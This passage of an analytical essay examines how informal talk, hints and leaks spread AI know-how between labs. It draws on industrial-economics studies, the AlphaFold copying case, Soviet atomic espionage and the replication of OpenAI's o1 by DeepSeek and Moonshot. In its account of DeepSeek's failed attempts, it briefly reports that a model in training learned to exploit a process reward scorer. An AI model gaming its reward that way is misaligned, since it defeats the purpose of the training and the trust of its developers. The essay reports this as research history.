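Von Hippel explained these differences with a small model. Suppose two competing companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece that both companies know earns each of them a profit of R. A piece that only one company knows earns it R + ΔR, where ΔR is the value of having it alone. If both companies tell, each earns 2R. If both stay silent, each earns R + ΔR. If only one tells, the teller earns R because its piece is no longer exclusive, and the listener earns 2R + ΔR from the two pieces. Mutual telling therefore beats mutual silence when R is larger than ΔR. The table gives invented figures, with R set at 10 throughout.

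| Value of exclusivity (ΔR) | Both tell | Both stay silent | Only one tells | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the companies don't compete | 20 each | 10 each | Teller 10, listener 20 | Telling costs nothing |
| 4: the know-how is convenient | 20 each | 14 each | Teller 10, listener 24 | Trading, if each side repays the other |
| 25: the know-how is decisive | 20 each | 35 each | Teller 10, listener 45 | Silence |

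With ΔR at 4, each company does best on any single occasion by listening and saying nothing. It earns 24 instead of 20 if the other shares, and 14 instead of 10 if the other doesn't. But if both stay silent, each earns 14, when each could have earned 20 by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Taking turns withholding is also worse than sharing every time, since 24 and 10 average only 17. The two engineers keep trading because they expect to need each other again.

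Von Hippel thought that most proprietary know-how is convenient to have, but that any competent firm could work it out for itself with some time and money. The value of keeping the same know-how exclusive can change, though. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they exchanged most things freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. Then they stopped, because a rival no longer had time to solve the problem for itself, and any help might decide who won. They started talking again once the contract was awarded. Von Hippel called this evidence anecdotal, but the pause would be unexpected if the engineers were simply careless.

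His reasoning also explains why quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade securities, keep their secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reports that people at these firms told him they could destroy their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He took the firms' secrecy as proof that labs could also keep their secrets with better security. But a trading strategy loses nearly all its value once a rival uses it, so R is close to zero and nobody gains from a swap. Even a secret that is easy to tell leaks only if the person who holds it has a reason to share it.

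If the model holds for AI labs, researchers would freely swap fixes for common nuisances, such as faulty chips that interrupt a long training run, but keep quiet about an unreleased training method. After its release they would talk about it more freely, as the aerospace engineers did. Shlegeris thinks that if one lab pulled far ahead because its own AI systems were speeding up its research, it would become more secretive, and gossip might stop. In von Hippel's terms, exclusivity would then be worth more than any favour a rival could return.

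The model also helps to explain why Shlegeris gets his best gossip about one company from friends at another. Von Hippel noted that somebody who receives know-how doesn't care who developed it, so a company can trade what it has learned from others while the information is still new. Two researchers from different labs can discuss a third lab's methods without revealing their own employers' methods. Only the third lab loses, and none of its employees are in the conversation. A leaked secret may therefore spread further than one still inside a company, since people have less reason to protect a competitor's work than their own company's.

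### A larger test

Von Hippel had evidence from eleven companies. Stephan Schrader tested the idea on a larger sample in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990). In August 1987 he mailed a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at 127 American minimill and specialty steel companies, and got 294 usable replies. Because people tend to give flattering answers about how they usually behave, Schrader asked half of the managers about the last time they had given technical information to someone at another steel company, and the other half about the last time they had refused.

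In Schrader's survey, 83 per cent of the managers who replied had given information to colleagues at other companies at least once in the previous year. Sixty-one per cent rated such colleagues as an important source for themselves, and on average only colleagues in their own company ranked clearly higher. In 29.4 per cent of the cases where a manager gave information, the two companies sold similar products to the same customers, so they were probably competitors. Refusals were less common, and 43 of the managers whom Schrader asked to describe one had not refused anybody all year.

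He then compared the two sets of cases to see which circumstances made a manager more likely to answer. The expectation of help in return made the largest difference, and managers also answered more readily when the person asking knew the technology well. They held back when the two companies competed, when the information mattered to their own company, or when the other person could not easily have got it elsewhere. These results fit von Hippel's account. Friendship made no measurable difference, although Schrader thought it might determine who feels able to ask.

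The managers were reporting their own conduct, and some may have remembered being more prudent than they were. They also rated their companies' economic success on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.8 among managers whose companies took part in informal exchange and 4.7 among the rest. Schrader believed that exchange improves performance, but a successful company is also a more attractive partner, so success could instead lead to more exchange.

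Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms to measure how long secrets last, which neither study did. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally had details of how the new thing worked within about a year. Mansfield regarded this as leakage, which would discourage companies from innovating. Von Hippel suggested that part of it might be trade, in which the innovators got something in return, but Mansfield's averages don't distinguish trade from leakage.

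Information can reach a rival long before the rival visibly uses it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, used citations to trace how ideas spread between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time a company needs to act on an idea and write about it, so the idea may have reached the company sooner.

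### What carries over to AI labs

The habit of helping people who can help you back probably carries over from steel to AI, because it depends on how experts deal with one another and hardly at all on steel. Schrader cites Everett Rogers, who studied the semiconductor industry in 1982 and concluded that its most valuable information travelled mainly through informal channels and that people had to give information to get it. Semiconductor technology changes at a pace much closer to AI's than steel technology does. An AI researcher who has something interesting to say at dinner will presumably hear more than one who hasn't, too.

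The minimills' managers approved of the exchange, but OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni and his two colleagues suggests that AI labs do not. The labs are more like other industries von Hippel found, where engineers traded know-how partly in secret and their managers did not necessarily agree. When the trade is secret, nobody checks whether the company benefits. An engineer may gain a reputation, a friendship or a better job offer, none of which goes to his employer.

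Schrader warned that his findings might not hold in industries where people change jobs often and where it is hard to connect one person's work with the company's success. Both conditions fit the AI labs. He thought aerospace might differ too, but a pilot study there found patterns like those in steel. Von Hippel also saw a limit on self-interested talk, since an engineer who hopes to impress future employers has to avoid seeming disloyal to the current one. A researcher thinking about her next job would therefore do best to share minor know-how freely but keep important methods to herself.

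That strategy requires her to know which things are small. Steel managers could tell. Schrader analysed their descriptions and found that a piece of information's importance to their own company was separate from its importance to the person asking. The judgement is harder for an AI researcher, because a valuable hint can sound harmless. Even in steel, the production people who explained the rolling technique apparently saw no harm in it.

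San Francisco also seems to lack the steel industry's rule against passing on another company's know-how. The gossip that Shlegeris hears would have broken it. Steel managers told Schrader that a company which received information could tell others that it existed and refer them to the source, but was not supposed to hand it on. This kept know-how shared as a favour from spreading beyond the two companies. News of bad behaviour travelled fast, so a manager who broke the rule could lose several partners at once.

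The minimills shared much more know-how than researchers can at a party. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) calls information sticky when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. Operating a furnace involves a lot of sticky information, and the steel companies shared it by visiting each other's plants and training each other's workers. No frontier lab would let a competitor's engineers sit in on a training run. Researchers can exchange only what they can say aloud, which leaves out most of their tacit knowledge.

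Mansfield's figures are the least applicable to AI. A manufacturer in the 1980s could tolerate rivals learning the details after a year, because they still had to build or convert a factory. An AI lab's lead may be shorter than a year. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, describes recent Chinese models as similar to the American frontier models of three to nine months earlier. Information that took a year to leak would have arrived too late to help the Chinese labs. Either informal talk spreads information much faster in AI than it did in Mansfield's industries, or followers have been catching up by other means, such as published papers and distillation.

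### How far the talk reaches

In the spring of 2026, Lambert toured Chinese AI labs with a group of American and British writers and researchers, several of whom published accounts. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (no relation to Lambert's Interconnects), estimated in *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that the group met researchers from roughly 85 per cent of the country's leading labs. Over nine days in four cities, the group spoke with their hosts in conference rooms, over pizza and in hotel lobbies.

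Xu found that many of the core researchers were interns in their mid-twenties, still working on their doctorates, with the same access to data and compute as full-time staff. Most had never studied abroad, but they could discuss technical matters in English fairly easily, and he describes them as "terminally online (especially on X/Twitter)". Their English and their time on X would let them read an OpenAI employee's post within hours. More than one lab told him that scouting academic conferences for ideas had lately been a waste of time, because the frontier has moved on by the time a paper is accepted. Xu does not say that the researchers take ideas from X, though they probably do at least sometimes.

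China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a British analyst in the same group, also describes this attention to the West. It reports that technicians were eager to exchange technical knowledge and followed the visitors on X as they left. One researcher said his team judged new models partly by what Western evaluators wrote, including Interconnects and SemiAnalysis, which published the longer account of GPT-4. A rumour that starts among friends in San Francisco can therefore reach a lab in Beijing if somebody writes it down, even if no Chinese researcher has met the people who started it.

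A researcher who talks freely at a San Francisco party may have a wider audience than the people in the conversation. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley culture and contributes to The Atlantic, describes her work as interviewing AI researchers and "eavesdropping at SF house parties". Nothing in that description suggests that she publishes training methods.

The visitors also shared information in person. Xu recounts a meeting at which the group questioned its host for nearly two hours. "In the spirit of reciprocity", they then told the Chinese researchers roughly how many GPUs, the chips used to train models, OpenAI has per researcher. The researchers were astonished. This is the clearest first-hand report of a know-how trade in AI, and it closely matches von Hippel's description, since the visitors had received information and felt they owed some in return. The figure was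 OpenAI's, so they gave up nothing of their own by sharing it. Xu does not give the number or say how the group learned it.

Learning how much compute a richer lab gives its staff was probably more striking than useful to the Chinese researchers, since it did not give them any more compute. They told the visitors how their own labs allocated chips. Some said their labs split them 3:1:1 between research, pretraining and post-training, and others said research got about half. Xu published those figures within weeks, without naming the labs.

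Some hosts doubted that their guests had much to offer in return. An anonymous Chinese source told The Beijing News that, outside top American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the hosts had more practical experience than the visiting scholars. The source also hoped the exchange would spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. China Chatbot warns that everybody the group met was trying to make a good impression. The published accounts also come from people who travelled together and attended many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had gone separately.

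Beijing seems to have a gossip network too. Lambert compared the city to the San Francisco Bay Area because a rival lab was often a short walk or taxi ride away. Researchers told him that moving between labs was normal, as it is in America. He heard only respect for competitors, whereas in the United States, he writes, "sparks fly quickly" when he meets lab staff off the record. A reader who said he worked at one of the Chinese labs replied that tribalism in China was real, though milder, and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Hostility between companies could reduce the exchange of know-how in San Francisco by making people less willing to help each other, but neither man mentions such an effect.

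Researchers from the two countries were in personal contact before this tour. Matthew White, who travelled with Lambert, says in *Eight Days in China* that he has built relationships in China's AI community for several years, partly by hosting Chinese researchers and founders at the PyTorch Conference, a meeting for users of the PyTorch machine learning software. At such meetings, a researcher from Beijing can ask follow-up questions, which is rarely possible with a post on X.

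More information probably reaches China through informal talk than leaves it that way. Lambert notes that Chinese scientists have no equivalent of the large American podcasts that make researchers famous, and he found them reluctant to comment on anything beyond their work. Junyang Lin's essay is unusual in that respect. Americans learn about Chinese methods mainly from the models and papers Chinese labs release.

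None of the visitors reports a specific American secret that reached a Chinese lab through private conversation. But Lambert thought the labs' staff were unusually good at solving problems that someone elsewhere had already shown to be solvable. For them, a post announcing that a method works may be nearly as useful as a private conversation about it.

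## How much can a follower do with a hint?

A hint is useful to a follower because much of the follower's work is search. The follower has a list of ideas that might produce the capability it wants, but it can't tell beforehand which will, so it has to build and test them until one does. A hint lets it test the better ideas first.

### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, a follower sees twelve possible directions that look equally likely, and exactly one of them works. The follower tests them one at a time, and each test takes three weeks. The working direction could turn up on any test from the first to the twelfth, so finding it should take 6.5 tests on average, or 19.5 weeks.

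Suppose someone at the leading lab now lets slip that the answer is one of three particular directions. If the hint is reliable, the search takes two tests on average, or 6 weeks, which saves the follower 13.5 weeks. Narrowing twelve options to three takes only as much information as the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

Few hints are that reliable. Suppose this one is right 80 per cent of the time. When it is right, the follower still needs two tests on average. When it is wrong, the follower wastes three tests and then needs an average of five more to search the remaining nine directions, for eight in all. The expected search is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 tests, or 9.6 weeks.

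If a hint is right with probability p, the same calculation gives an average of 8 − 6p tests. When p is 25 per cent, this equals the 6.5 tests needed without a hint. Three directions picked at random would also include the right one 25 per cent of the time. A follower can therefore gain from a fairly unreliable rumour, as long as it is right more often than a random pick.

Knowing what failed helps less in this example. A follower who learns that three of the twelve directions don't work still has nine to search, which takes five tests, or 15 weeks.

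| What the follower has heard | Expected tests | Expected weeks | Longest possible search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 19.5 | 36 weeks |
| Three directions, certainly including the right one | 2 | 6 | 9 weeks |
| Three directions, 80% likely to include it | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36 weeks |
| Three directions, 25% likely to include it | 6.5 | 19.5 | 36 weeks |
| Three directions that certainly fail | 5 | 15 | 27 weeks |

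The reliable hint cuts the longest possible search from 36 weeks to 9. The 80 per cent hint halves the average search but leaves the longest at 36 weeks, because a misled team may still have to try everything. A manager who must promise a result by a fixed date gets much less from the second hint than the averages suggest.

### What changes the saving

A team that can test all twelve directions at once finds the answer in three weeks with or without the hint, so the hint saves only the compute for nine tests. A team that can run three tests at a time needs 7.5 weeks on average without the hint and 3 weeks with it. The hint saves that team 4.5 weeks, compared with 13.5 weeks for the team that runs one test at a time. Hints save the most time for developers who have too few chips or people to run many tests at once.

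The follower also has to turn the idea into a finished model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that even a company that instantly knew how to copy a rival's innovations would need a new training run of perhaps three months. With 13 weeks for that run and 8 weeks of engineering added to the example, the reliable hint shortens the whole project by only a third, from 40.5 weeks to 27, although it cuts the search by more than two thirds.

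Epoch AI also notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and concludes that they still have to pay for experiments despite what they learn from rivals. This fits the example, in which even a reliable hint leaves some testing to do. But in some of those experiments the developers were presumably trying something new, and no hint from a rival could have replaced that work.

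Real tests are also less clear than the ones in the example. A good idea can fail its first trial because of a programming error or because the trial was too small. Suppose a test of the right direction misses it half the time, and a team that reaches the end of its list without success starts again at the top. Without a hint, the team now expects to run 18.5 tests, which take more than a year. With the reliable hint, it expects to run 5, which take 15 weeks. The hint saves 40.5 weeks, three times as much as when tests never missed. A remark about scale is especially helpful because a team that knows how much compute the method needs can make its first trial large enough.

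The same persistence wastes tests when the hint is wrong. A team that trusts a false rumour will blame its own work for three failed tests and run them again. Suppose again that tests never miss the right method, and that the hint is right half the time. A team that moves on after three failures needs 5 tests on average, against 6.5 with no hint. If it repeats the three tests once before moving on, its average rises to 6.5, so the hint hasn't helped. If it persists any longer, it would have done better without the hint. Developers who followed false trails after OpenAI released o1 faced this danger. A team can't easily tell whether its tests failed because the hint was wrong or because the tests missed.

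The example also assumes that the twelve directions look equally likely. Experienced researchers can guess better than that, a skill they call taste, and a hint adds nothing if they would have tried the right three first anyway. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the history of atomic spying suggests for AI, argues that spies can't easily pass taste on because so much of it is tacit. A hint gives the follower one result of somebody else's taste, but the follower has to rely on its own for the next problem.

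### Knowing that it can be done

The team in the example knew that one of its twelve directions would work, which nobody knows before a capability has been demonstrated. Suppose the team thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that anything on its list works. If nothing does, it will spend 36 weeks finding out. On average it would search for about 31 weeks for a 30 per cent chance of success, or more than 100 weeks per success. Once a rival has shown the result, and the team is sure that its list contains the method, the figure falls to 19.5 weeks. Many managers would then approve a project they would have turned down before.

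An existence proof also changes what the team should conclude from failure. Without one, nine failed tests lower the 30 per cent chance to just under 10, and the team would be sensible to stop. With one, each of the last three directions has a one-in-three chance after nine failures, so the team should carry on.

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He was writing about the atomic bomb, and thought the only secret about it that the United States might have kept was that it was possible. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but Wiener also gave an example from his own war work. Secrecy separated three military projects that needed the solution to the same kind of integral equation,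 so each had to discover it independently. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, probably more, and thought that in one case a very slight amount of consultation would have been enough to warn him. Wiener disliked secrecy and was estimating from memory, but few other people have estimated how much delay a missing hint causes.

Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough makes the others realise that they could do it too, and they put a lot of effort into reproducing it. The name comes from the story that runners found it easier to break four minutes once Roger Bannister had done it. Labs generally finish a model some time before they announce it, so followers get this encouragement late unless an employee mentions the result early.

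### Copying AlphaFold 2 from a talk

Epoch AI's main example involves AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a protein structure prediction contest, by a wide margin. DeepMind described the approach at the contest's conference but did not publish the method until the following July. Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, felt as if she had just lost her job, according to Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. Within seven months she and her colleagues had a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which they published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper.

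They knew more than that the problem was solvable. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that DeepMind had presented at the conference:

- The network starts from the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up against one another, where earlier programs started from statistics calculated from them.
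- It uses attention, which relates distant parts of the chain better than the older technique did.
- It has two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts, and passes information back and forth between them.
- It refines the positions of the atoms directly.
- Training adjusts the whole network at once, working backwards from errors in the final structure.

One program can use several of these ingredients, so the team tested combinations. Five ingredients allow 31 combinations, and the team could have built each of them in many ways. With no published method to follow, it tried a wide variety of ways to pass information between the parts of the network. A version with two tracks clearly beat the laboratory's earlier program. The team then added a third track, for positions in three-dimensional space, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. The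 hints had led the team to a design different from AlphaFold 2, where reasoning about positions came only after the first two tracks had finished.

RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read the scores off a chart as 80.3 per cent for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely predicted structures match the real ones. Baek and colleagues thought the gap might come from their limited hardware, differences in design, or DeepMind's heavier computation for each prediction. They couldn't tell which, and a hint about direction would not have helped them find out. Still, in blind tests between May and June 2021, their program outperformed every other public server in the comparison while DeepMind's method was still unpublished.

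This is unusually good evidence, because the followers recorded what they had learned from the talk and what they built from it. Baker told the journal *Science*, in a remark that GeekWire repeats, that "our work is really based on their advances". But we can't know how far the laboratory would have got in seven months without the talk. The laboratory was also an exceptionally strong follower, whose earlier program was the next best method after AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Training the new program took four weeks on 64 chips, according to Epoch AI, which a university could afford. A frontier language model needs far more computing power, so an equally good hint would not let an academic group copy one.

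### Which secret of the bomb mattered?

After the Second World War, American officials disagreed about how much hints could help a rival build an atomic bomb. On 11 August 1945, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, allowed this because he thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical ones, which the report left out. His opponents in the government thought a rival could save a lot of time just by knowing the general outlines of the American programme. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong".

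According to Gordin, the Soviet project used the report as a general guide to ways of separating isotopes (the step that produces usable uranium), as a checklist of problems to solve, and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Readers could also guess from its omissions which methods probably didn't work. So although the report deliberately left out the technical secrets, it still helped at several of the levels where a researcher's remark can help a follower.

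The details mattered too. Soviet spies had collected about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in August 1949. The design was useful because the Western Allies controlled the best uranium ore, and the simpler type of bomb needed enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union could produce only slowly and at great expense. Soviet scientists had both the outline and the details, so their success doesn't show which helped more.

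Historians also disagree about how much time the spying saved. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which would mean it saved two to three years. Gordin points out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, and doubts that they saved any time, although they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats his estimate as an informed guess.

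Both effects appear in the worked example. The follower with a reliable hint still has to test the right direction, just as Soviet scientists had to check the design. But it avoids testing the wrong directions and no longer risks a 36-week search. Soviet scientists could rely on the design partly because two spies had delivered it, which made American deception less likely. A researcher who hears the same rumour twice in San Francisco has much weaker confirmation, since both versions may come from one person.

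Holloway adds that Soviet physicists could use the intelligence because they were already so advanced. The same was true of Baker's laboratory. A weak team may not understand a hint or be able to act on it, whereas a very strong one might have found the answer soon anyway. Skilled teams that are short of chips, time or confidence probably gain the most.

The Soviet case also weakens Wiener's claim that the possibility of a bomb was the one secret worth keeping. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, urged Stalin to start research in 1942, when he only suspected that the Allies had a programme. The Soviet project began three years before Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, so a follower may start on a suspicion if the prize is large enough.

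### Ideas, data and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, create a data hazard, which is what Groves guarded against. A general idea creates an idea hazard if a well-prepared developer can work out the details alone, and Groves's critics thought he had overlooked this hazard. Bostrom notes that a demonstration alone is sometimes enough to help.

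Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, arises when somebody draws attention to an especially powerful idea that is already public. An adversary faces "a vast search task", and pointing to a promising part of it makes the search easier. The hint in the worked example was an attention hazard, because the follower already knew all twelve directions and the hint only changed the order of testing. The rumours about GPT-4 were too, because the mixture of experts was already public. A remark that added a thirteenth direction would be an idea hazard. If only that direction worked, a follower who had not heard the remark would spend 36 weeks testing its list and find nothing.

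Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. Developers could draw the same inference when Sutskever declines to discuss a particular idea on a podcast, or when OpenAI opens a leak investigation after a report about a new training technique. The inference could be wrong, since companies also investigate leaks of things that don't work. But in the worked example the follower needs only slightly better odds than a random pick, which a visible effort to hide something may well provide.

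## What did followers learn from hints about OpenAI's o1?

OpenAI kept the method behind its o1 model secret, but several of its researchers discussed the model in public. About four months after o1's first release, two Chinese companies matched its scores on a mathematics competition and published reports on how they had done it. OpenAI's researchers had said that the gains came from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, but had not explained how to do it. Other clues, some older than the model, suggested more complicated methods, which several followers also tried.

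### From Q* to o1

Rumours about an OpenAI project called Q* (read "Q star") began to circulate in November 2023. Outsiders had little to go on except the name. In reinforcement learning, Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it, and the star marks the value under the best possible strategy. The name also resembles A*, a classic algorithm for finding the best route through a network of possible steps. It therefore suggested to researchers a program that estimates how good each step of a solution is and searches for the best sequence of steps, though a project's name need not describe how it works.

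People read too much into o1's code name, Strawberry, which also leaked. Many assumed it referred to a popular joke at the time, that language models could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that his team had worried the joke was popular because of an internal leak, but that as far as they knew it was a coincidence. His colleague Hunter Lightman believed that somebody had been eating strawberries when the team needed a name.

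OpenAI released a preview of o1, and a smaller model called o1-mini, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk to the company's online community on 3 October, Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI gave the models' scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 13 per cent of the problems, the preview about 56 per cent, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, 83 per cent. Followers now knew that a model could reach such scores, and anybody could test the preview.

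### What OpenAI's researchers said

OpenAI approved both the podcast and the talk, since it hosted the talk and put forward three of its staff for the podcast. Some of what the researchers said only repeated the company's written announcement. Ilge Akkaya told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had trained the o1 models "with RL to be able to think". El-Kishky described a very large-scale RL algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and repeated the announcement's two findings about compute.

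Their account of the work was more informative. Brown said that he and his colleagues had long discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. When they eventually tried letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline, those abilities emerged almost by themselves. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI on mathematics and had helped build several systems specially for it. The new method, after "a bunch of fixes", beat all of them. He had doubted that a model that only predicts the next token could backtrack from a mistake, until he read chains of thought in which it did. A follower could infer that a general method had beaten specialised ones, and that nobody had needed to program the backtracking.

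In the forum talk, a listener asked what it means technically for a model to think. El-Kishky answered that the model tries things out "within the context itself", meaning in the text it is writing. In a tree search, by contrast, a separate program keeps many partial solutions and decides which to extend. Brown had also told the podcast that Monte Carlo tree search was a form of reasoning that suited the board game Go but not poker, while o1's way of thinking was general. Neither man ruled out tree search during training, but a careful listener would have considered tree search less likely.

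When someone asked whether changes in the training data could explain the improvement, Giambattista Parascandolo, who led a research team at OpenAI, replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. Hongyu Ren came closest to giving an implementation detail when he said that, for o1-mini, the team had given reasoning-related material more weight in pretraining and had then put the model through the same high-compute RL.

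Brown also explained that longer thinking helps with problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku puzzles. He thought that many problems in science and mathematics share this property. A follower who wondered where the rewards came from could have guessed that OpenAI trained on such problems because a computer can mark them, though Brown did not say so.

### What they kept back

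The researchers did not give model sizes or amounts of compute, list the training tasks, or describe how they scored an attempt. An OpenAI engineer in the forum audience asked whether the team had explored any direction that had not worked. The answer was hundreds, "probably too many to list out", and the speakers did not name any.

OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary. The company had published a few complete examples, including one in which the model works out a cipher by trying and rejecting several theories. Pat Grady of Sequoia noted that the announcement cited competition as one reason for hiding the chain of thought. Brown said the decision had not been contentious, and compared sharing the chain of thought to sharing a frontier model's weights. A competitor with thousands of complete chains could train its own model to imitate them.

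Some of the talk about o1 was misleading, probably by accident. Sequoia Capital introduced its episode by describing o1 as a combination of language models and "AlphaGo-style" deep RL. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was famous for its tree search. At the forum, a researcher about to join OpenAI asked how a model should decide how much compute to spend on "reasoning and searching". The speakers answered that the model decides for itself, and nobody commented on the word "searching".

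### Rival guesses about the method

Anyone who had followed the rumours and talks could have guessed that o1 used tree search, process reward models or plain RL on long chains of thought.

In a tree search, the model proposes several next steps, and a value model, serving as the value function Sutskever discussed, rates each one. The program extends the promising branches, drops the others and repeats. Developers can use the search while the model answers a question. They can also train the model on the solutions the search finds, so that it reaches them more directly next time. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, had learned this way to play better than any human, and the name Q* fitted the idea well.

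A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. This could speed up learning, because a model that makes its only mistake in step 14 can get credit for the first 13. Lightman was first author on a well-known paper about the technique, so a follower who looked up the o1 team's publications would have come across it early.

Plain RL on long chains of thought needs neither a search program nor a judge of individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the version that DeepSeek used. The model makes 16 attempts at a question, and a program checks the final answers. The model earns a second reward of equal weight for marking off its reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the others by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the spread. If 4 of the 16 are right, for example, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores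 about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of an attempt more or less likely according to that score, within limits on how far one update may change the model.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already answers correctly some of the time, which matters for interpreting DeepSeek's success.

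Outsiders still took search seriously three months after o1 appeared. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1 released that December, names search alongside learning in its title.

### What followers tried

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported two attempts within weeks of each other. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning*, the group began with beam search, a form of tree search that keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. GPT-4 improved some of the steps, and the group fine-tuned a model on the results. For scoring individual steps, the group found that o1-mini's judgements worked better than Math-Shepherd, an existing way of training process reward models. The group's first interpretation of the hints therefore combined tree search with process rewards.

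In the second attempt, published in November 2024 as part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) distilled OpenAI's own model instead of trying to reconstruct its method. Because the chain of thought was hidden, they asked o1-mini to expand its summaries into full reasoning, then fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The group announced that it had surpassed o1-preview, but at OpenAI's own figure of 56 per cent, o1-preview would have solved about 17. The group also complained that many other developers were distilling o1 without admitting it.

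DeepSeek also tried the complicated methods. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two failures "in the early stages" of the project and explains why they happened.

- **Process reward models.** The researchers found it hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer, a problem called reward hacking, and retraining the scorer cost extra compute. They still found the scorers useful for choosing among finished answers.
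- **Monte Carlo tree search.** They prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, searched among the steps with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the answers that the search found. But a language model has vastly more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. When the team limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, and everything else depended on it.

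The researchers add that their failures do not prove that these methods cannot work, and later work supports this caution. *TreeRL* (June 2025) accepts that a process reward model built separately from a search added almost nothing to RL. Its method runs a redesigned tree search during training and uses the tree to score the steps, and it reports gains from both changes. Tree search was the wrong approach for a follower that wanted to match o1 quickly, but it may work for a developer with more time.

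DeepSeek also failed at first because its models were too small. The team first tried RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion. The models' AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. RL was the right approach, and a hint about scale might have prevented these early failures. OpenAI's researchers had said that their RL was very large, but not how large the model has to be. Ren had even described o1-mini as a small model, which could easily have encouraged a follower to start small.

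### 20 January 2025

The two successful followers, DeepSeek and the Beijing company Moonshot AI, published R1 and Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, 109 days after the forum talk. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from an online course on training with human feedback, gives that date for both and calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1. It made R1-Zero by applying RL to the pretrained version of its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, without fine-tuning it first. The model trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer throughout the run, and it began to write "wait" and reconsider, much as Lightman had described. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed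 languages, so DeepSeek built R1 by fine-tuning on a few thousand written examples before further rounds of RL.

Moonshot's report, which circulates in Chinese as *KIMI K1.5* (2025), gives a score of 77.5 per cent on the same competition and attributes it to a simple RL framework without Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models. It also states that earlier published work on RL for language models had not produced competitive results. If so, followers could not have found a complete method in the literature.

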